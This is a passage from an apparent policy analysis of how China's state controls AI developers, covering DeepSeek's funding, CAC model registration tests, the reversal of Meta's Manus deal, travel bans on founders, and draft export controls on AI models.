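Lin argues that DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors more because computing power was scarce than because it wanted to align with the state, and that it favoured investors that could provide access to computing infrastructure over those that could offer only cash. This doesn't fit the first round well, because state investors supplied just 2% of the money. It fits the second better, because China Mobile and China Telecom, which both provide cloud services, together contributed about 11 billion yuan. But that was only about two-fifths of the state money, and much of the rest came from financial institutions such as Citic Securities and China Life, which don't have data centres to offer. Yang Xiaoxiao reports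 that DeepSeek looked for investors whose businesses complemented its own, which describes Tencent as well as China Mobile. Computing power was probably one of several things DeepSeek wanted from its investors, along with customers and perhaps some political protection.

Both accounts also leave out Liang's own aims. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek's managers told potential investors that research would come before short-term profit, and that Liang promised to keep developing open models while pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Liang has enough of the votes to pursue a goal that neither the market nor the Party has set.

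The price war among AI developers is the best evidence against the strong version of Nye and Sun's claim. In 2025 China's leaders called on industries, including AI, to stop competing on price. In 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75%, and Lin expected its competitors to retaliate. A company aligned with the state would probably have held back. DeepSeek seems to accommodate the state when it gives up little by doing so, as when it gave Huawei early access to a model, but to follow its own interests when it could lose customers.

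## State permission for AI models, foreign deals, travel and exports

A Chinese developer needs clearance from the CAC before offering a chatbot to the public. Since early 2025 the authorities have also stepped in when AI companies wanted to send staff abroad, sell themselves to a foreign buyer, take American money or license a model overseas. Some of these controls let officials refuse in advance, and they had no procedure for doing that when Didi listed in New York. But in the best-known case, Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus, they acted after the sale had closed and made the two companies undo it.

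### Registering a public AI service

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Under the draft, a provider had to guarantee that its training data were true and accurate, which no one can do for a large part of the internet. Companies and legal scholars objected, and the final rules, in force since 15 August 2023, were much milder:

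| | Draft of April 2023 | Final rules of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | Services to the public only, with research and internal use expressly left out |
| Training data | Guarantee that they are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
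| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop it, retrain the model and report, with no fixed deadline |
| Users | Check their real identities | Sign a service agreement with them |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own, since other laws apply |

Lobbying is probably only part of the explanation. The CAC issued the draft alone, but it issued the final version with six other agencies, including the NDRC and the science and industry ministries, whose jobs include promoting the technology. The Carnegie Endowment traces two earlier sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at the platforms. The Party's long-standing worry about online content prompted these rules, but these people worked out the details. A company with researchers in that circle can object to a rule while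 it is still a draft, without challenging any leader.

The final rules kept a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion, and the CAC runs it as a registration procedure. A developer applies through the CAC office in its province and submits its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its data-labeling instructions, a list of blocked keywords and test questions. An app that only calls a registered model goes through a lighter procedure.

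TC260-003, a technical standard of February 2024, sets out what the developer's own assessment has to show. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model must answer 90% of those acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. A developer could pass this refusal test by blocking everything political, so the standard adds ordinary questions about subjects such as China's history and political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. Staff also check 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable.

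Officials then test the model themselves. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that local CAC officials were asking models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others batches of questions, many about Xi and politically sensitive topics. The officials also reviewed training data. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months.

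The rules set no deadline for the CAC's decision. Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the rules took effect, so the CAC can approve a model quickly when it wants to. A developer loses customers when a review is slow, and one that doesn't know why it failed the review will probably block more content than the CAC asked it to.

Article 2 of the final rules excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a very capable model and have its engineers use it internally to write code for a year without ever applying to register it. The CAC's tests would reveal little about such a model's abilities, because they check for five groups of risks, none of which is a measure of capability.

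A general AI law could fill this gap. The legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

### Manus goes to Singapore, then to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, a young company with Chinese founders, released it by invitation in March 2025, and people were soon reselling invitation codes. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* reports that sceptics wondered whether the company had made a technical breakthrough or cleverly combined other companies' models. In April, Butterfly Effect raised about $75 million at a valuation of roughly $500 million, in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark.

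In the summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and cut its Chinese workforce. Kenneth Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, describes a common pattern in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), in which start-ups set up companies offshore to reach foreign capital and escape restrictions on exports, data and investment, while still drawing on Chinese engineers. Researchers at Fudan University, quoted by 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, called this going abroad "bathing-style", meaning that the company washes off its origins on the way.

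Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Neither company published a price, but Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) put it at around $2 billion and reported that Meta completed the purchase before the end of the month.

Much of what happened next is known only from anonymous sources:

| Date | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after 29 December 2025 | The National Security Commission calls the sale "conspiratorial" | Financial Times, citing two people who learned of the outcome later |
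| 8 January 2026 | The commerce ministry says it will assess the sale with other agencies | Ministry spokesperson |
| March 2026 | The NDRC summons two founders and bars them from leaving China | Financial Times, citing three people |
| 27 April 2026 | The NDRC's review office prohibits the purchase and orders the parties to undo it | Official notice |
| June and July 2026 | Early investors, including Tencent, prepare to buy Manus back | Press reports |
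| 11 August 2026 | Manus says it will operate independently again | Company statement |

### The Security Commission and the agencies

The Financial Times reported that the National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, saw the sale as an attempt to hollow out China's technology base. The commission's reports usually go directly to senior Party leaders, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal*. If this is right, a Party body condemned the deal before any ministry publicly examined it, and the ministries then had to find a legal way to act on that view.

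The public events are compatible with this, but they don't confirm it. The commerce ministry commented ten days after the announcement, and it might well have done so without prompting, since one of America's largest technology companies had just bought a celebrated Chinese product. The two sources heard about the assessment afterwards, and they didn't say that Xi had given an order or even read the report.

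The NDRC, the commerce ministry and the competition authority all took part in the review. Takshashila Institution's *China, Meta, Manus, and the new shape of high-tech geopolitics* (2026) repeats the Financial Times' report that they used investment, export control and competition law at the same time. The commerce ministry had at first mentioned export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, but the NDRC eventually used the security review of *inbound* foreign investment, which surprised many of the lawyers following the case.

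An investment review was a convenient choice because, to use export controls, officials would have had to show that Manus had transferred a technology on the restricted list. Lawyers whom Caixin consulted thought parts of the product might match the list but expected difficulties with the evidence, and much of the agent ran on other companies' models. For an investment review, officials need a foreign investor who gains control of a business in a sensitive field, and a judgement that this endangers national security. The fields include "key technologies" and important internet services. An investor can have control with much less than a majority of the shares, since material influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology also counts.

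A full review takes 105 working days, or about five months, in stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last stage. They can clear a deal, attach conditions, or prohibit it and make the parties undo it. Under the measures, which took effect in 2021, companies are supposed to file before they invest. The NDRC reportedly questioned the founders about possible breaches of investment rules, which suggests that nobody had filed.

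But the measures apply to foreign investment *in China*. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* points out that the buyer was a Delaware corporation and that the company that appeared in public on the other side was registered in Singapore. Zhou answers that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business, so a company remains Chinese if its technology, engineers and data come mostly from China. This is a reasonable reading, because the rules also cover indirect investment. Under it, founders have to guess how long they would need to be abroad, or how much they would need to rebuild there, before the NDRC stopped regarding their company as Chinese.

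### One sentence

The official notice of 27 April was one sentence long. In the English version, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the review office prohibited foreign investment in the project "in accordance with laws and regulations" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The notice didn't name Meta, cite an article of any law or give a reason.

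Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gave a fuller explanation. Its commentary, *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, did name Meta, and the rest of the title said that the decision was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. A company can't rely on such a commentary in a dispute with the NDRC, but it was the closest thing to official guidance that anyone received.

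The order was the first publicly confirmed use of the review to undo a cross-border AI deal, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026). Geopolitechs explains that companies often sound out regulators while still designing a deal, and then change it or give up. Officials may have stopped earlier sales in this way without leaving any record.

The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"* reports that Meta said the purchase had complied with applicable law. Meta had begun to build Manus into its own products. To obey the order, it would have to give up control, get its $2 billion back and destroy the data, technology and documents it had acquired, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). Meta's engineers would still remember what they had seen, and USCC adds that Manus's team may have picked up some of Meta's knowledge too.

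The NDRC had leverage over Meta even though it couldn't send inspectors to California. Meta's platforms are blocked in China, but the company took in $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, nine times the price of Manus. Manus's founders were also in China, and Semafor's *What China’s biggest entrepreneurs don’t get* described them as "essentially hostages" while Meta's lawyers looked for a way out.

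In June the early investors HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were planning to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) adds that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. A month later Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*). So private investors were to pay for reversing the acquisition, and the state does not seem to have taken a stake.

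Manus announced the separation on 11 August, three and a half months after the order. It said it would delete some data going back to late December, when Meta bought it. The company attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", in a statement quoted in AFP's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the company was running normally under its original founders by early September. It isn't publicly known whether the founders are allowed to leave China again.

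### The officials who worried

The Financial Times' sources said some officials feared that such aggressive measures would discourage the technology industry. Semafor's *China tech startups feel chilling effect after Beijing blocks Manus sale* (2026) supported this concern, reporting the day after the order that entrepreneurs with ties to both countries were already rethinking their plans.

These officials had less evidence for their case than critics of the draft games rules had in December 2023. Tencent's share price fell within hours of that draft, but Manus had no traded shares. If the order persuades a few talented people to start their next company in Singapore or California, no stock index will show it, and the leaders may not hear of it for years.

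### Ant and Manus compared

The authorities could stop Ant's listing ten days after Ma's speech because it still needed their permission. With Manus, they had no permission left to withhold. They took four months to issue an order and then had to wait for two companies, their lawyers and a group of investors to carry it out. But they did reverse a completed sale outside China, which is much harder than suspending a listing in Shanghai.

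The NDRC's legal basis was stronger because it used a five-year-old review procedure, whereas the Shanghai exchange relied on a regulatory change that the state had made the day before the exchange halted Ant's listing. But the exchange explained its decision more fully. It cited its rules and described how they applied, so Ant's investors could read the stated reason even if they didn't believe it.

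The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Xi personally made the decision on Ant. Reports on Manus mention the National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, but no one has described a personal order from him. Xi would normally see a commission report of that importance, so the difference may only reflect what the journalists' sources knew. In 2020 the securities regulator had approved the Ant listing that the PBOC wanted restrained, while in 2026 three agencies appear to have agreed on Manus from January. An early assessment by the commission would explain that agreement well, but so would the lack of any agency with a reason to want Manus sold.

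### Passports

The Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao were based in Singapore. In March, officials questioned them at a meeting at the NDRC in Beijing and then told them they couldn't leave the country, according to the Financial Times account in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). China's exit and entry law lets central government departments impose such an order, called an exit ban, on a person whose departure might endanger national security, without charging that person with a crime. The authorities have not confirmed the bans or said which provision they used.

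An exit ban works only on someone who is in China, and other founders will have noticed how these two came to be there. But the ban put pressure on the people whose cooperation the NDRC most needed. Xiao had become a vice-president at Meta after the sale, and Meta could hardly run its new business with Xiao stuck in Beijing.

Officials had begun to impose milder travel restrictions on AI specialists a year earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities on their return. In March 2025 The Information reported that the hedge fund behind DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports, and that officials in Zhejiang province were screening investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders.

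It isn't clear who wanted the passports held. The provincial government may have asked for it, but DeepSeek also had its own reason to keep competitors from hiring its researchers. Either way, travel limits protect knowledge that export rules can't easily control, because the most valuable knowledge about training a model is in the heads of perhaps a few dozen people. But researchers who can't go to conferences learn less from others, and some will prefer employers who let them keep their passports.

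### American money

According to Geopolitechs, Bloomberg reported three days before the Manus order that China was considering barring its top technology companies, including leading AI start-ups, from accepting American investment without government approval. USCC adds that the authorities had told MiroMind, another AI company, not to relocate, and had given similar warnings to Moonshot and StepFun while the two were exploring share sales.

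None of these instructions is public, and a warning to three companies does not establish a general rule. But the published rules were moving in the same direction. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes how the securities regulator was also tightening controls on "red chip" structures at the time, in which a Chinese business lists abroad or in Hong Kong through an offshore holding company. A State Council regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. 荣 explains that it governs what AI companies do with their staff and shares when they expand abroad.

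Chinese developers wanted American capital for good reasons. USCC notes that private investment stagnated in China in 2025 while it surged in the United States. A developer that has to turn away American funds depends more on Tencent, rich founders and state investors. DeepSeek could dictate terms to all of them in 2026, but a weaker company probably couldn't. Limits on foreign money can therefore increase the state's influence as an investor, even if officials introduced them only to protect technology.

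### Models as controlled exports

An open-weight model is hard to control after its release, because anyone may already have copied it. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) about possible limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China, a research firm, thought these talks could change how Chinese companies release their model weights. It also thought the authorities were trying to balance the models' competitiveness against the security risks.

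On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies for export control, of which 23 concern AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology. The banned technologies include large models trained on the country's "core data" and high-performance agents made for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

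The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions, which 荣 lists:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Take a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word, and that learned from 30 trillion tokens. A common estimate multiplies the active parameters by the tokens and by six:

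6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations

That is about a tenth of the first threshold, and the model is also below the second. The draft would still cover it if it ranked ninth in the world. The ranking condition therefore covers developers who get good results from little computing power, which Chinese companies have had to learn to do. It is also the vaguest of the three conditions. A model could drop out of the top ten, and no longer be covered, because a competitor in California released a better one.

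Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten, according to 荣. In practice, the draft would mainly affect ERNIE, because the draft exempts technology that is already public and the other companies have published their models' weights.

Most ordinary foreign use is also exempt. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) lists access through websites, apps, subscription software and programming interfaces, which let developers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. The controls would apply when a company installs an unpublished restricted model on servers abroad, licenses the technology to a foreign customer or transfers control of itself to a foreign owner.

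The last of these would cover another case like Manus, which 荣 credits with pushing the policy forward. The section on agents comes close to describing a product like Manus. It covers technology that can break a task into 20 or more steps, coordinate 60 agents or choose correctly among 200 outside tools, each with a minimum success rate. If the list had been in force in 2025, officials would have found it much easier to prove that Manus needed a licence. As with Didi, the authorities first acted under a doubtful reading of the existing rules and then wrote rules that fitted the case.

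The consultation closed on 15 November, and the list was still a draft in early December. But one part took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires companies to register certain transfers of the listed technologies before making them.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax get through

Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-linked account, announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure for releasing their models openly and licensing them abroad. The draft had appeared six days earlier, so the companies had either acted very quickly or prepared with the ministries beforehand.

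Reports disagree on what DeepSeek and MiniMax had received. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported state approval, while 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that they had completed registration formalities. Officials can refuse approval, whereas registration only requires a company to tell them what it is going to do. The published arrangement is only a registration, but few developers would go ahead against an official's advice.

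Foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models for almost two years by then, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so the clearance didn't open a new market. It mattered more for future models. MiniMax's registration covers some models it had recently released and some it hadn't. The exemption for public technology helps a company only after a model is released, while registration lets officials look at the model before then.

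In return, the companies got clearer rules. A brokerage analyst told 财联社 that many foreign customers had been holding back because they weren't sure what Chinese law allowed, and that a working procedure should reassure them. The founder of an AI start-up said that smaller companies had previously had to judge the limits for themselves and had been cautious. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CCTV-linked account stressed that AI companies could carry on with commercialisation "as usual". After the alarm over Manus, the authorities evidently wanted to show that most foreign business was still welcome.

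Set against the four powers of control, these measures mostly let the authorities stop things:

| Control | Who used it | Stop | Direct | See | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services | CAC and its provincial offices | The launch of a service | What the model may say | Test answers and some training data | No |
| Security review of foreign investment | NDRC, with the commerce ministry | A sale, even a completed one | Through conditions on a deal | Documents about the deal | No, but it can force an owner to sell |
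| Exit bans | NDRC, reportedly | A person's departure | Indirectly, through pressure on founders | What founders say under questioning | No |
| Travel limits on AI staff | Officials and DeepSeek's hedge fund, reportedly | Trips abroad | No | Contacts abroad, through briefings | No |
| Limits on American capital and relocation | Authorities not publicly identified | An investment or a move | Where a company is based and who funds it | Plans for share sales | No |
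| Export controls on AI (draft, with registration in force) | Commerce and science ministries | Transfers abroad, once the list is final | No | Models a company plans to release or license abroad | No |

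## What carries over from platforms to frontier AI developers

Officials can now stop much of what AI companies want to do. But most of the evidence on who makes such decisions still comes from the crackdown, and that evidence concerns a lender, a shopping site and a ride-hailing app. Applying it to frontier AI developers assumes that the two groups of companies are alike in the relevant ways.

### The same regulators, founders and courts

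The CAC investigated Didi in 2021 and, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026. The CAC also decides which chatbots the public may use. AI founders therefore deal with some of the same officials as platform founders did, and those officials now have five years of experience.

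The founders mostly live in China, where the state can reach them, as it did the Manus founders. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that since 15 September 2026, new rules have let the authorities bar citizens from leaving the country if officials think they endanger its industrial or technological security. Some leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed permission to travel. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that officials have told some executives that their spouses and children need permission too, even for short trips. A founder whose family needs permission to travel has another reason to avoid disputes with the government. The family requirement isn't a general ban, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many families it covers.

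Companies have no better recourse to the courts than they had in 2021. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *China's Tech Tightrope*, Angela Zhang says that American technology companies almost always challenge the European Commission's decisions in court and occasionally win, and that officials there don't hold it against them. In China, she says, companies almost never confront the government directly. Nothing suggests that a developer whose model fails the CAC's tests would behave differently.

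### Four differences

AI is a strategic priority for China's leaders in a way that online shopping never was. When the authorities stopped Ant's share sale, people could still pay with Alipay, so the leaders gave up little that they wanted. Closing a leading AI laboratory for a year would set back their effort to catch up with the United States in AI.

This could protect the developers or expose them. Zhang thinks China's leaders could tolerate Jack Ma's business while it sold clothes and toys, but not once it moved into finance and investors valued Ant above JPMorgan. AI developers could lose the leaders' tolerance in a similar way if their models become important to the army, the police or the wider economy. The travel rules suggest that officials already see AI developers as closer to finance than to shopping.

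Building a frontier model also depends on knowledge that few people have. China Newsweek's *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026) reports that Chi Yu joined DeepSeek as an intern in July 2023, in the first year of a doctorate. Nobody there had yet worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and Liang Wenfeng asked Chi to teach him. Chi built the first version of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning system. If people like Chi resign, whoever takes over the company gets its computers and old code but may not be able to build the next model.

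The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects China to steer its laboratories rather than seize them, mainly because a nationalised laboratory could fall behind if its best researchers left or spent their time reporting to officials, even with priority access to the state's computing power. Ant's value, by contrast, lay largely in its users and its contracts with banks, which it would have kept under new management. The authorities seem aware of the risk of losing researchers. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that officials in Zhejiang told headhunters to stop approaching DeepSeek's staff, which protected the company as well as the state.

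Another difference is that an AI model can matter before its public release, so inspecting it at launch can be too late. Didi had to offer its app to passengers to earn anything, so the CAC could hurt it by having the app removed. An AI developer can use an unreleased model to write its own software or speed up its research, or give it to a few chosen customers. Because its Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, withheld it from the public in 2026 and shared it with selected companies. By June, an American intelligence agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to press reports cited by the Cairo Review.

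Finally, nobody can recall published weights. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents the release as a national achievement. If China's leaders change their minds, they can order Chinese websites to delete the files and punish Moonshot, but copies on servers abroad will keep working. Moonshot can't withdraw the model from a user it dislikes either, so publishing weights is one of the few decisions that leaves neither the state nor the developer in control of the model.

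### A new DeepSeek model, step by step

Suppose DeepSeek decides in early 2027 to build a successor to its V4 model. The table lists who could use each of the four powers of control along the way.

| Step | Stop | Direct | See | Take over | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the project | Liang, or officials through private pressure | Liang and senior researchers | Company staff | No known procedure | Good on Liang, poor on contacts with officials |
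| Getting chips | The US government and Chinese ministries | Chinese ministries, by favouring Huawei | Sellers, customs officers and data centres | The state, for chips in its own centres | Good on policy, poor on single orders |
| Training | Liang, or officials who learn of it | Researchers | Company staff | Security agencies, probably, by demanding the files | Poor |
| Internal use | Liang, or officials who learn of it | Liang and staff | Company staff | Security agencies, probably, by demanding a copy | Very poor |
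| Domestic release | The CAC | The CAC on content, DeepSeek on the rest | The CAC, in part | No known procedure | Good |
| Export | The commerce and science ministries, before publication | DeepSeek, within the ministries' limits | The ministries, in part | Nobody, once the weights are public | Fairly good, but the rules are new |

**Choosing the project.** Liang decides what DeepSeek works on, and the goal is still artificial general intelligence, according to Jiang (2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*) and Li (2026, *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth*). Researchers have a lot of freedom within that goal. Chi recalls that Liang set no performance targets, let people start in their own way and questioned them closely on technical details at weekly meetings. But Chi worked there for only a year, when the company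 was small.

Investors and customers may since have changed DeepSeek's priorities. Song (2026), in *压力给到梁文锋一边了*, argues that the company has put more emphasis on low prices and commercial services since it began to raise money. In November 2026 it started charging developers separately for tools such as web search, and almost seven months after V4 it still hadn't released a new top model. There is no comparable public evidence of officials changing DeepSeek's research plans. This is only mildly reassuring, because a private request from an official would not appear in the company register. Zhang called the company "quite independent" in early 2025, though she expected it would have to stay in close contact with the government.

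DeepSeek's access to chips depends on two governments, because the United States restricts what Nvidia can sell to China and Chinese officials restrict what companies may buy. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that the Chinese state gives its heaviest support to semiconductors and leaves software frameworks largely to the big technology companies. If DeepSeek can't get Nvidia's chips, it might train on Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which joins up to 8,192 chips into one system, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

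Zhang (2026) argues that the state invested in DeepSeek to coordinate its products with the rest of the Chinese AI supply chain. The national AI fund's stake is too small to force this. Any coordination probably happens because DeepSeek needs chips and the stake gives officials a regular occasion to discuss them. Early reports also exaggerated the state's part. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, wrote in May that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government, but private investors provided nearly all the money in that round.

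Neither government can assume it knows about every chip. Lin reports that Chinese developers have smuggled restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

When DeepSeek trains a model, its researchers choose the data and methods, and Liang decides how much computing power they get. Officials could stop the training by sending police to the data centre or, if DeepSeek rents capacity from a state-owned company, by having that company switch off the machines. But they would have to know about the training first, and DeepSeek doesn't have to announce it. An inspector at the data centre could see the machines and a falling error rate, but would need help from DeepSeek's staff to judge what the model might be able to do.

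The rules on generative AI don't cover a model that DeepSeek uses only internally. The Data Security Law might, because its definition of data seems broad enough to include a file of model weights. The Ministry of State Security could then demand the file, and the state could run the model without owning any shares in DeepSeek. This would be far easier than taking over Ant, because no one could copy Ant's business as a file. But the ministry would have only that version of the model and would still need the researchers to improve it. There is no public evidence that an agency has demanded a model from DeepSeek, but there would be none even if one had.

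**Domestic release.** Officials have the clearest power at this step, since DeepSeek can't offer the model to the public in China until the CAC registers it. Registration has become routine. The Carnegie Endowment counts 238 generative AI services filed with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Carnegie suggests that officials may worry less about chatbots than about social media because a chatbot's mistake reaches only one user at a time.

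The CAC's investigation in September 2026 suggests that the agency learns little from registration. On 10 September, Anthropic published a 154-page report alleging that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been sending their users' questions to Claude without telling them. CAC officials then visited both companies and questioned executives and staff about how much data had leaked, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of the press reports. The officials were concerned that military, police and company data might have reached an American company.

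If these accounts are right, the CAC learned from a foreign competitor where Chinese users' questions were going, even though it had registered the services and could inspect them. Sources inside the companies may have warned it earlier, but the timing suggests they didn't. Anthropic and American agencies had also accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that Alibaba isn't the focus although its campaign was larger. This choice of targets suggests that the CAC cared about data leaving China and not about how Chinese companies improved their models.

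**Export.** DeepSeek would have to register the new model before licensing it abroad. Once the draft export list is final, DeepSeek might also need a licence if the model ranked in the world's top ten. Song cites a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that put one of DeepSeek's smaller models, V4.1 Flash, 14th in late October. A new top model would be more likely to reach the top ten. If DeepSeek publishes the weights with the ministries' consent, the ministries lose control over that model the same day.

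Officials have the most power over DeepSeek when it needs something from outside the company, such as chips, permission to serve the public or access to foreign customers. A developer that already had enough chips and kept its best model private would face very few official checks, and the platforms never had that option.

### Competition the state struggles to manage

Lin argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does, and that the central government can't fully control the competition it encouraged. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Zhang credits DeepSeek with starting that price war. The companies also hire researchers away from one another, sometimes with offers worth millions. The leaders' appeals in 2025 didn't stop the price cuts.

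Provincial governments make the contest harder to stop, because each wants credit for the next DeepSeek, and some support companies in other provinces. Lin cites Anhui's AI plan, which justifies the province's investments by competition with other regions rather than by national security or instructions from Beijing. If Anhui is typical, the Chinese state is not acting as a single body in this market.

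*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) gives the state a larger role. Yu starts from the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage includes power stations, computing centres in the western provinces, guaranteed demand for Chinese chips and universities that train engineers according to plan. Companies then compete on this stage, an arrangement Yu calls "managed pluralism". Lin sees officials as improvising, whereas Yu thinks they shape the conditions for competition and leave the result open.

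Zhang and the management scholar Alex Yang take this further in Sinica's *The Platform State*. They compare the Chinese government to Apple, which doesn't write most of the apps in its store but sets the terms for those who do. They think this helps with the leaders' shortage of information, because officials can watch which company wins instead of guessing which has the best technology. Watching the market works for prices and products, but it's less useful for a model that a company hasn't released, since it has no market results yet.

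Lin has good evidence on prices and recruitment, but it doesn't show that the companies hold the power officials lack, because a price war weakens every company in it. In 2020 Ant was the only company of its kind and size, whereas China's leaders could lose any one of today's AI developers and still have several good ones. Fierce competition may therefore make it harder for the state to direct the industry but easier to discipline a single company.

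The obvious objection to Lin is that leaders who tolerate competition can stop tolerating it, as they did with for-profit school tutoring companies in 2021. Lin partly accepts this, noting that the freedom AI companies enjoyed did not last and that founders now expect government direction to follow any period of open competition. The government was lenient with the platforms for about ten years before Ma's speech, so a few lenient years for AI developers are weak evidence of how it will treat them later.

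But closing an industry is much simpler than restraining it. The leaders wanted to eliminate the tutoring business, and they don't want to eliminate the AI industry. Lin writes that they have tried for years to reduce the overcapacity they helped create in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, with limited success. By Zhang and Yang's account, more than 400 electric car makers have gone out of business since 2018, and officials still complain about price wars. The reply refutes the view that AI companies are safe from the state, but it doesn't show that the state can get the AI industry it wants.

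### How much the Ant case should count

A calculation with invented probabilities illustrates what Ant's case does and doesn't show about who was in control. It starts by giving a probability of one third to each of three candidates: the top leader, the Party and state institutions, and the companies. The next step is to ask how likely the halt of Ant's share sale would have been if each had been in charge.

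If Xi decides such matters, a halt after Ma's speech was quite likely, say 0.8. If the institutions decide, it was a little less likely, say 0.6, because the securities regulator had approved the sale and the agencies might not have settled their dispute in time. If large companies can do as they like, it was very unlikely, say 0.1. Since the starting probabilities are equal, each candidate's new probability is its own number divided by the sum of all three:

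0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.5

- Top leader: 0.8 ÷ 1.5 = 53%
- Institutions: 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 40%
- Companies: 0.1 ÷ 1.5 = 7%

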